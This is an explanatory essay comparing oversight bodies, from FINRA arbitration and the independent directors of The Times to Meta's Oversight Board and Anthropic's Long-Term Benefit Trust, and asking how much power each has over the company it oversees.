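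The selection process also affects the whole pool of candidates. FINRA pays arbitrators only for cases they hear, so those who want work have a reason to avoid being struck. Firms study arbitrators' records more closely than customers do, so the safest way to get chosen is to favour firms. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to their data and estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. They attributed about 60% of the difference to firms' better use of their strikes and the other 40% to arbitrators favouring firms to get chosen. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the measured 50% difference in selection.

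Egan and colleagues also used the model to test proposed reforms. It predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to lose if firms struck them out. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment also earned more than usual, and they became more truthful, but the plants had no say in choosing them. Giving each side more strikes would hurt customers too, since firms would use the extra strikes better.

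These findings complicate the earlier example of ten honest candidates, in which the company and its critics each struck out three names. That removed both extremes only because the critics knew which candidates were the most patient. If the critics had struck out names at random while the company struck out the three least patient, the average handover order would have come in year 7 instead of year 5.5.

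An AI company, like a brokerage, would probably know more about the candidates than the other side does. It works with many of the people who understand its technology, and it can afford to study what the rest have written. Critics could narrow the gap by pooling what they know about candidates, as specialist lawyers do for customers. Competition among candidates would be harder to deal with. People who hope to join a prestigious oversight body may soften what they write about its sponsor years before anyone offers them a seat. Even well-informed critics would then have few blunt candidates to choose from.

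### The independent directors of The Times

Auditors and arbitrators deal with many similar cases. A guardian of a company's values may face only a few important decisions, often about people. When Murdoch agreed to buy The Times and The Sunday Times in January 1981, he gave formal undertakings to protect their editorial independence. The papers already had a small group of independent national directors, and the undertakings, as Times Newspapers (1981) announced them, strengthened it:

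- Nobody could appoint or remove an editor without the agreement of a majority of the independent directors.
- The directors had to approve new members of their own group and any future sale of the papers.
- They would be available to arbitrate unresolved disputes.
- Editors would control their papers' political policy and take no instructions from the owner on the selection of news and opinion, though the company's board would set their budget.

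Murdoch agreed to write these promises into the company's articles of association and to deposit them with the Secretary of State for Trade. On paper, the directors had a binding veto and a say over their own membership, and a government minister could hold Murdoch to his promises.

Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, was gone within about a year. According to *Cross Words* in the London Review of Books, his deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor tried to resign in early 1982. The chairman refused to let them go, asked for Evans's resignation instead, and named Douglas-Home as the next editor. Evans held on for several days. According to a newspaper report from the time, archived in Papers Past, he was in contact with some of the independent directors, who were arranging a special meeting. On 15 March it emerged that he had resigned and that the directors had been asked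 to approve his successor.

The directors' veto covered dismissals, but Time's *Evans is out in London* pointed out that Evans had technically resigned. In the House of Commons two weeks later, one MP called it constructive dismissal, meaning that an employer had forced someone out without formally firing him. The trade secretary, John Biffen, replied that nobody had broken the undertakings, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. Biffen argued that if Evans thought the company was forcing him out, he could have taken his case to the independent directors but "chose not to use" that mechanism.

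Biffen was probably right about the wording. But under his reading, the editor had to invoke the protection himself, and an editor who appealed successfully would still have had to work for an owner who wanted him gone. Thirty years later, Evans and Murdoch gave a public inquiry into the press conflicting accounts of what had happened, as Ponsford (2012) reported in *Sir Harold Evans*.

The directors had more leverage over appointments. In 2013 the company, by then called News UK, wanted John Witherow to edit The Times while it was still negotiating with the directors over the future of its 1981 undertakings. News UK's *Statement on appointment of The Times editor* defended the choice as a way to give the paper stable leadership during the talks. The directors later confirmed Witherow and a new Sunday Times editor, and InPublishing quoted the company reaffirming its commitment to the undertakings.

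Those promises ended in February 2022, when the UK government (2022) released News UK from them at the company's request. The government's *Invitation to Comment* shows that both editors and the independent directors had supported the application. Press Gazette reported that the law no longer required the company to keep six independent directors, and that the company proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor and mediate disputes. The need for a minister's consent had kept the promises in force for 41 years, though the owner might have preferred to drop them much earlier.

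### The Dow Jones special committee

In 2007 the Bancroft family sold Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. As a condition of the sale, the family required a committee on editorial integrity that could veto the hiring and firing of the top editors, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its five members each earned $100,000 a year, according to Fox Business' *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal*. They were entitled to access all of the company's books, records, facilities and staff.

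In April 2008 the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned after eleven months. The committee found out afterwards. It complained that the process "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement and promised to be more active in the search for a successor, according to Newswatch's *WSJ editor's resignation process flawed* (2008). But the agreement gave the committee no stated role when an editor resigned, according to Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial committee meets to discuss ME resignation* (2008). Talking Biz News also carried one account that Brauchli's new managers had told him they would prefer to choose their own editor.

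The media critic Jack Shafer saw this as a repeat of what had happened to Evans and called for the committee to be abolished. Dean Starkman, a former Journal reporter, thought the committee should have intervened even though Brauchli had not objected. In a piece quoted by Talking Biz News, he argued that the committee's duties were to the newspaper and its readers, and that Brauchli could not waive them. His argument supports letting an arbiter open cases itself, since a body that waits for a complaint depends on someone inside the company being willing to make one.

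However, Brauchli wrote in his resignation letter, which Talking Biz News published, that the new management had "scrupulously" avoided imposing political or business views on the Journal's coverage. The agreement may have deterred the interference that the Bancrofts feared, or News Corp may never have intended any. Brauchli, who reportedly left with a settlement, may also have had reason not to criticize the company.

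In 2011, Les Hinton, the chief executive of Dow Jones, resigned over phone hacking at the British newspapers he had previously run for News Corp. The committee announced that it had found no evidence of hacking or other wrongdoing at Dow Jones, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Two US senators, Barbara Boxer and Jay Rockefeller, then asked why the committee appeared to rule out further investigation despite its broad rights to information. The committee may have been correct about Dow Jones, but a right to see records does little good if its holders are reluctant to use it.

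Both newspaper cases involve the same owner, and people remember them because the guardians failed, so they can't show how often such bodies fail. They do show a weakness in the guardians' powers. Each veto covered only dismissals, so the owner could get the same result through a resignation. An AI company's oversight body could face a similar problem if it could veto only changes to a published constitution, because the company could change the private guidance or the training instead.

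### Foundations that control companies

Neither newspaper body had enough shares to outvote the owner, but in Denmark the body meant to protect a company is often its controlling owner. Founders of several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, left controlling stakes to foundations, which are nonprofits with no owners. A foundation's charter sets out its purpose, which usually includes looking after the company and giving money to science or charity. The founder cannot take the shares back, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

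Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies for more than two decades. He and various co-authors found that the companies are, on average, about as profitable as those with ordinary investors. They also tend to borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Successful founders may be more likely to set up foundations, so the foundations may not be the cause of these results. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a company must decline when nobody at the top can pocket the profits.

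Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also compared more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies with one another. Companies did better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management, for example because fewer people served in both. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helps a foundation's directors judge the company objectively. This is relevant to AI companies that share directors with the bodies meant to oversee them, but the study measured economic performance, and a profitable company may still neglect its stated purpose.

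A controlling owner can prevail over a company's board, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to change much of the board at once, while the board preferred a more gradual renewal. When they could not agree, the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced in October that they would leave. Shareholders elected replacements in November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former head of the company, became the company's chair as well.

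No newspaper guardian had done anything comparable. The foundation held about three-quarters of the votes, so it could act without waiting for a complaint or persuading a minister. But Sørensen's double role reduced the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful. The dispute was also about commercial strategy, where the foundation's duty and its financial interest were aligned. It owned over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares, and its grants depend on what those shares earn. A foundation with a similar stake in an AI company would have good reason to remove directors who were running the business badly, but less reason to order a handover that made the company less profitable, because it would bear a large part of the loss.

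## How does Meta's Oversight Board work, and what happened when it disagreed with Meta?

Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Meta's Oversight Board owns no part of the company it oversees and has no say over who runs it. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only give advice on everything else. It has issued more than 200 of these orders and has often criticised Meta in public, so its record shows how a company responds to rulings against it by a body that it created and funds.

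### Who set up the Board, and who picks its members

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook (now Meta), proposed an outside body for disputes about content in 2018. His reason, which Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* quotes, was that the company should not make "so many important decisions about free expression and safety" alone. The company then built a structure with four parts:

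- Meta provides the money and appoints the trustees.
- The Oversight Board Trust, created in Delaware in October 2019, holds the money.
- A limited liability company, which the trust owns, employs the staff and signs contracts with the Board's members.
- The members decide the cases. There were 20 of them in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. According to Business Law Today (2019), Delaware law lets the creator of such a trust divide duties among the trustees and remove some they would normally owe. The protection the trust gives therefore depends heavily on what its creator put in the agreement.

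Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first trustees and co-chairs. It ran the search for trustees itself, with help from an executive search firm, according to its *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). The co-chairs then worked with the company to recruit the other members. Under the current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta no longer has a formal part in choosing members. A committee of members proposes candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority.

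Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Only the trustees can remove a member early, and only for breaking the code of conduct. The bylaws rule out removing anyone over a content decision. People who work for Meta and their spouses may not serve, according to Meta's *Oversight board facts*.

The trustees have less protection than the members. Under the December 2025 version of the trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta appoints all the trustees and names their chair. A trustee's first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three. Meta can, without giving a reason, make a trustee resign during the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one, which together cover 18 of the 36 months in a renewed term. The December amendment appears to have extended the window at the start of a renewed term from six months to twelve.

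Meta's power over the chair has changed too. Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) let the company remove the chair from that role only if the chair had broken its rules and the trust company that administers the money agreed. Meta no longer needs a reason, but a majority of the trustees must agree.

Trustees earn at least $200,000 a year and may not interfere in cases. They could still affect the Board's character by turning down an outspoken candidate, and Meta would have no visible part in that decision. Board members mostly choose their own colleagues, and the trustees sit between them and Meta. This gives members more distance from Meta than Gujarat's auditors had from the plants that hired them, but Meta still appoints the trustees and can replace them.

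### From a deleted post to a binding order

A typical case goes through five steps:

1. A user disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave one up. After using up Meta's own appeals, the user has 15 days to apply to the Board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of members selects the cases that it considers most important.
3. A panel of five members takes the case, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. It can put questions to Meta and to outside experts.
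4. The whole Board reviews the panel's draft and can vote to send the case to a new panel.
5. The Board publishes its decision, normally within 90 days of announcing the case. Meta then has seven days to carry it out.

The Board must finish urgent cases within 30 days. It accepts very few requests. In a little more than five years, it received millions of requests and published just over 200 decisions, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (April 2026).

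The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless complying could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity to do so. The Board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules or systems, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days. Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, a longer piece of advice on a general question, and may reject that too.

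Even Meta's promise to follow the Oversight Board's binding decisions is fairly weak. In the Board's trust agreement, which overrides the bylaws wherever the two conflict, Meta commits that it "intend[s] to follow" decisions on individual posts. A user whose post Meta refused to restore despite a Board decision would probably struggle to enforce that statement of intent in court. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

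Meta also controls the Oversight Board's access to much of the evidence. The board's bylaws entitle a panel to the post, its history and Meta's reasons for its decision. If the panel wants more, such as how many people saw the post, Meta can decline if it thinks the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, or because of legal, privacy or safety concerns.

The amendment rules are more balanced. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to remove any of the Board's authority by changing the part of the bylaws that sets out Meta's own commitments. But the members can't extend the Board's authority alone either, because any change to its charter needs Meta's consent. These rules protect the Board well in ordinary disputes about posts, but they also let Meta stop it from taking on new subjects.

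### Donald Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and set no end date. It then referred the case to the Board, which published its first decisions that month. In May the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump but wrong to do so indefinitely, because Facebook's rules didn't include that penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored his accounts in early 2023.

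The Board had good reason to decline to choose. A court that reviews a punishment doesn't normally invent a new one, and Facebook had handed the Board an awkward decision without first writing a rule for it. But this left the company to decide when one of the world's most prominent politicians could return. An arbiter of authority over AI values could be tempted to do the same. If a developer had published only vague conditions for a handover, the arbiter might tell it to write clearer ones, which would let the developer set the terms of its own replacement.

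The Board asked Facebook 46 questions during the case, and the company declined to answer seven, including some about how the platform's design had affected the reach of Trump's posts. The Board could report the refusals but could not force the company to answer.

### The cross-check programme

Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before the company removed them. Facebook referred the Trump case to the Board without mentioning the programme, and mentioned it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. It later told the Board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions.

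In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board complained the following month that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company conceded that its earlier description had been wrong. The newspaper had found out more than the Board, even though the Board had a right to question the company. An overseer can ask good questions only about things it already suspects, so access to records and staff matters as much as a company's duty to reply.

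Facebook then asked the Board for an advisory opinion on cross-check. In December 2022, the Board published its opinion with 32 recommendations, concluding that the programme served the company's business interests more than the human rights commitments Meta had cited. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the recommendations at least in part. This was substantial for advice with no legal force, though a leak had already embarrassed the company.

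Part of the problem remains. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly removing Instagram accounts linked to No Kings, a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. The Board said it was still unclear why those accounts had not been in cross-check, where a person would have reviewed them before they were removed.

### Hun Sen's video

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on his Facebook page. Meta left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. On June 29 the Board ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but in August declined to suspend the accounts, saying its policies did not support a suspension. The Cambodian government had meanwhile barred the Board's members from the country.

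Meta complied with the ruling and rejected the advice, as its rules allowed. But complying required little of Meta, because the video had been online for almost six months and most people who wanted to see it had presumably done so. Suspending a head of government shortly before or after an election would have been a much larger step, but that was only a recommendation. The members made some personal sacrifice in recommending it, which is good evidence that they were acting independently, but their independence didn't give them any more power over the outcome.

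Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) records that in the second half of 2025 the Board agreed for the first time to examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts. By June 2026 the Board was raising "serious questions" about due process in account bans, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

### The policy changes of January 2025

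The earlier disputes began with a post, an account or a programme, but in January 2025 Meta changed its rules. Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with community notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech, including those that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation.

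Meta had sometimes asked the Board for advice before major changes, but Engadget reported that it did not do so for these. This broke no rule, because the bylaws allow Meta to request policy advice but don't require it to. This is probably the most important episode in the Board's history for anyone hoping that such a body could judge large questions about a company's authority. Although Meta had given the Board the power to overrule it on single posts, it rewrote the standards for billions of posts without asking the Board's opinion.

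The Board's first public response was mild and welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. In April 2025 it was much sharper, and used a group of rulings on individual posts to criticise the wider policy. It said Meta had made the changes "hastily", as Rooprai (2026) recalls in the Reuters story *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*. It also objected that Meta had not disclosed "what, if any, prior human rights due diligence" it had carried out, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, but Meta kept its new policies.

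Later in 2025 Meta did ask the Board how to decide where to introduce community notes outside the United States. The Board advised caution in some countries, such as those with repressive governments, violent political divisions or large disinformation networks. In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding, which followed its advice. But it had not yet received the first report it had requested on how Meta would assess each country's risks, and it urged Meta not to treat community notes as a substitute for fact-checking.

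So the Board had some influence over how Meta extended the policy abroad, because Meta was willing to ask for its views. Meta hadn't asked before adopting the policy at home, and the Board had no influence over that decision.

### What the 75 per cent figure counts

Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner, but a response can be a refusal. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025.

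"Implemented" is probably too strong. Engadget attributes the same percentage to the Board and describes it as the share of recommendations after which Meta agreed to "at least some changes". If the percentage holds for all 326, Meta agreed to change something in about 245 cases and nothing in about 80. Those 245 would include recommendations that Meta had adopted in full, adopted in part, or only begun work on. Unlike the single percentage, the Board's own reports separate recommendations that Meta has shown, with published evidence, that it carried out from those where it only reports progress or says it was already doing the work.

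A simple count also gives every recommendation equal weight. For example, the Board wanted Meta to tell users more when it removes their posts after a government complains that they break local law. Meta reports this as a success, with the notification rate rising over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. That improved things for the people affected, but a simple count would treat it as balancing out Meta's refusal to suspend a prime minister who had threatened his opponents.

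Meta and the Board both publish these figures, and both have reasons to prefer a high number. Meta can present it as proof of accountability, and the Board as proof of influence. The Board may also avoid recommendations it expects Meta to reject, which would raise the percentage without making Meta more compliant.

Independent checking is difficult because Meta holds most of the evidence. An outside researcher can see whether the company has changed a published rule, but usually not whether its moderators or software apply the new version. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, has reported that even the Board doesn't always get the data it needs from Meta to check whether its advice has had any effect. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards work. Four years after the election, the Board complained that Meta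 still offered mainly counts of activity, such as how many accounts it had removed.

### The case for the Board, and the case against

The best-known account of how the Board came about is *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article by Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University. Klonick spent hundreds of hours interviewing and observing the Facebook team that designed the Board. She concluded that it had great potential to give users a part in governing private platforms and a right to fair procedure when a platform removes their posts. Before the Board existed, users who lost an appeal to Facebook had no further appeal within the system, and the company rarely had to explain its decisions.

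Klonick wrote before the Board had decided any cases, so her study is evidence about its design and the intentions behind it. The later record supports part of her argument. The Board publishes its reasoning, including dissents, and Meta has to reply. Without the Board, the public would have no official list of the questions Facebook refused to answer about Trump, and no detailed assessment of cross-check. It also counts in the Board's favour that Meta carried out the binding parts of the Trump and Hun Sen rulings, even though both rulings criticised the company.

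*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* takes the opposite view. The article calls it remarkable that academics and journalists have given so much attention and respect to a board whose authority depends on Meta's consent. That attention could help Meta, which can point to a court-like institution while keeping control of its policies. Other critics complain that the Board is too slow and hears too few cases to matter to most users.

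Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of the Board's job. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, in the Cardozo Law Review, describes a debate over whether the Board should mainly give individual users redress, make Meta more accountable, or limit the company's effects on human rights. The Board decides about forty cases a year, which is too few to provide much redress, but it has done considerably better at making Meta explain its decisions in public.

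A body that judges when a company should hand over its authority over AI values would need the power to rule on the company's own authority, which neither of the Board's current roles requires. The critics have the stronger case on this point. The Board's defenders can show that Meta obeys its rulings on single posts and listens to some of its advice, but those successes all come from areas where Meta chose to give the Board a say.

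### Why an irrevocable trust left the Board dependent

Meta put an initial $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. In *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board*, the Oversight Board stressed that these contributions were irrevocable and that the trust could spend them only on its stated purpose. Rooprai reports that in 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three more years.

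In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In April, Engadget added that Meta had handed over only half of the money set aside for 2028, which was already a smaller amount than before.

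On May 28 the Board announced that Meta would provide enough extra money to keep it operating through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza wrote that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations. The Board did not disclose the amount of the funding, but Platformer put it at $13 million, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which noted that the payment did not necessarily change any plan to end support afterwards. The $13 million is less than half of one year's funding at the minimum rate Meta promised in 2024.

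None of this required Meta to take any money back. The trust prevents Meta from reclaiming what it has given, but the Oversight Board's trust agreement doesn't require anyone to add more, except to cover certain insurance costs. The trustees can recommend a further contribution, and Meta decides whether to make one "in its sole and absolute discretion". The Board spends the money on salaries and running costs, so it has to ask Meta for more every few years.

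A large enough endowment could have avoided this. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, a budget of $30 million requires an endowment of $750 million. Meta's first two contributions totaled $280 million, which would support a budget of about $11 million at that rate. The rate is only illustrative, but it shows the difference between funding an institution for some years and funding it permanently. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take back the money already in it, but that is a much weaker protection than the guaranteed income Hamilton wanted for judges.

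The agreement lets other American donors contribute. But a technology company would probably want the Board to do some work for it in return, and the Board would need Meta's consent to change its governing documents to allow that. The trustees would also need Meta's consent to move the money to another trust with a similar purpose. Meta can therefore stop funding the Board and also make it harder for the Board to replace the money.

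Platformer linked these cuts to changing priorities at Meta, which was moving moderation work from people to automated systems and looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure, so they aren't proof of retaliation. The Board has also continued to speak publicly. MediaPost reported its criticism of account bans eight days after it announced the new money, and it issued statements on Latin America and on elections in the autumn. This is evidence against the view that the Board would stay silent to survive, though outsiders can't see any criticism that members decided to leave out. The effect on capacity is more certain, because a Board with fewer staff and fewer referrals will examine less of what Meta does, however independent its members are.

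### Appeals Centre Europe

In 2024 the trust also helped create a second body on a different model, by providing the starting grant for Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives users the right to take moderation disputes to certified bodies outside the courts, and the Centre is one of these. Engadget reports that Meta readily agreed to the changes the grant required in the governing documents.

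The Centre handles disputes with several companies, including Meta's competitors, and charges the platforms fees for its work. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, so it has less power than the Oversight Board over any single post. But the law obliges platforms to engage with certified bodies, and the Centre doesn't depend on any one company's continued voluntary support, whereas the Board depends on Meta's.

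### What the Board can say about Meta's AI

The Board's work on AI has mostly concerned what people post. According to heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, the Board reviewed an altered video of President Joe Biden early in 2024 and criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media for focusing on the technology behind a video instead of the harm it might do. Meta changed how it labelled AI-generated content later that year. The Board has also ruled on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, which Turner describes as the first case of its kind.

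More recently, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local UK politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Meta had decided to leave the video up, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. The Board has recommended better tools for detecting AI-generated material and closer cooperation with other platforms. It now employs someone to lead its work on AI and automation.

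These decisions influence how Meta treats AI-generated posts on its platforms, but they don't determine how Meta's own models behave. The Oversight Board's bylaws let it review users' posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not content on WhatsApp, Messenger or in private messages on Instagram. If someone copied a chatbot's answer into a Facebook post, the Board could order Meta to take the post down, but it couldn't order Meta to retrain the chatbot or rule on whether the chatbot should give an opinion on abortion.

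The Board could recommend such changes if a case raised the issue, and Meta could request an advisory opinion on its models, but Meta could reject the advice in either case. The Board currently has no authority over the values of Meta's models. The trust's purpose, which covers "content governance on one or more online platforms", might be broad enough to include rules for a public chatbot, but giving the Board authority over those rules would still require changes to its charter or bylaws, and therefore Meta's agreement.

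Some Board members want a larger role in AI, including at other companies. After Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, the Board published an analysis by one of its members, Suzanne Nossel, who argued that Claude needed the kind of oversight the Board provides for Meta. Engadget points out that members have an interest in expanding their own remit. Nossel's argument still has some force, because the Board has spent years comparing a company's written principles with its decisions.

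The Board began discussing this expansion with Meta in autumn 2025. An anonymous source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the Board, though none had said so publicly. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed to the necessary changes. It had once encouraged the Board to work for other social media companies, but it now competes directly with the AI developers, and the Board's members know confidential details of how Meta runs its platforms. Meta's commercial concern is reasonable, but because the changes need its agreement, it can decide whether the Board may oversee other companies.

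## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of stock that lets its trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It does not rule on cases and cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its powers are roughly the opposite of those of Meta's Oversight Board.

Directors can replace the chief executive, who can change how Anthropic trains Claude, so the trustees' power to choose directors gives them more potential influence over a model's values than the Oversight Board's members have. But the trustees need all four of their seats for a board majority, and a committee of the board can refuse their choice for one of those seats. Anthropic's seven founders also gained 50.1% of the general stockholder vote when the company went public in November 2026.

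### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021, then spent two years revising the plan before the committee was due to elect anyone. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the resulting trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who had earlier suggested an oversight board to Facebook, also worked on the trust.

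Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust, like the one that funds Meta's Board. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, rather than money, and the stock's power doesn't shrink with use. The trustees must use that power to make sure Anthropic balances profit with its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trust has five seats for voting trustees, plus an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow job is to keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

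At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It phased in their power because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. The board later grew to seven, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

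Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have chosen their own successors since. Under the 2023 terms, they had to consult the directors and the chief executive about each appointment and consider their views. Zinner, working from the final prospectus of November 2026, writes that the existing trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, with advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Trustees can serve any number of one-year terms.

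Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide on renewals, so Anthropic cannot simply drop a trustee who annoys it, as Meta can with the trustees behind its Board. If Anthropic decided, the short terms would be a serious weakness, for the reason Hamilton gave about judges who hope for reappointment. A trustee who keeps pressing for a confrontation with Anthropic could still lose the seat within a year if most of the others want to avoid one. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees face regular review by their peers.

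### Why the lawyers included an override

The designers had to decide who could change the trust if it worked badly. According to Morley and colleagues, the 2023 terms allowed major changes in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

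The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense, because once the trustees had chosen most of the board, they would in effect be negotiating with themselves. The stockholder override is harder to reconcile with the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, on the theory that by then the company would have more experience with the trust and the technology would be more dangerous.

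Their reasoning deserves some weight, because the structure was untested, the trustees were unelected, and five people with an irreversible power to replace a company's leadership could do a lot of damage. Anthropic said it wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but also that such an arrangement was rarely right the first time.

The override also fits the rest of the trust's design, which aimed for closeness to the company as much as distance from it. Morley and colleagues mention both "a degree of independence" and "a close working relationship". That closeness helps the trust advise Anthropic's board and choose good directors. The trust would need more distance to judge whether Anthropic should lose some of its authority, but nobody in 2023 described that as its role.

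### The charter and the trust agreement

For three years, outsiders couldn't tell how much power stockholders had to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the terms. It argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

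Anthropic's corporate charter sets out what the Class T share can do, and the trust agreement sets out who votes that share and under what rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter as it stood in October 2026, just before the listing. That version contained no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Anthropic could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. An earlier version had also required three-quarters of the directors to approve changes to the trust's powers. On a board of five with three directors elected by the trust, at least two of those three would have had to approve any weakening of its powers.

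loops concluded that the override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still private. This is a less comforting place for it than it might seem. Someone able to rewrite the trust agreement could leave every power of the Class T share intact and change the people who use it.

Anthropic published the agreement on October 26, 2026, with its application to list its shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the exhibits, which include:

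- five charter and bylaw documents
- an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement
- the trust agreement and a founders' agreement

Large parts of the company's commercial contracts are blacked out. The list doesn't separately name the 2023 agreement on the trustees' access to information, which may now be part of another document. It also doesn't name the "Voting Agreement" that loops had found mentioned in the charter and worried might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced the Voting Agreement.

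Anthropic deserves some credit for the publication, but it came when securities law required the company to disclose its governance to investors. The public had been relying on the trust since 2023, based mostly on a summary.

### What the listing changed

Before the listing, ordinary stockholders elected two directors, investors with preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it, has five classes:

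| Class | Who holds it | General stockholder vote | Special powers | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four directors, with an exception for one of them | No |
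| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters | No |

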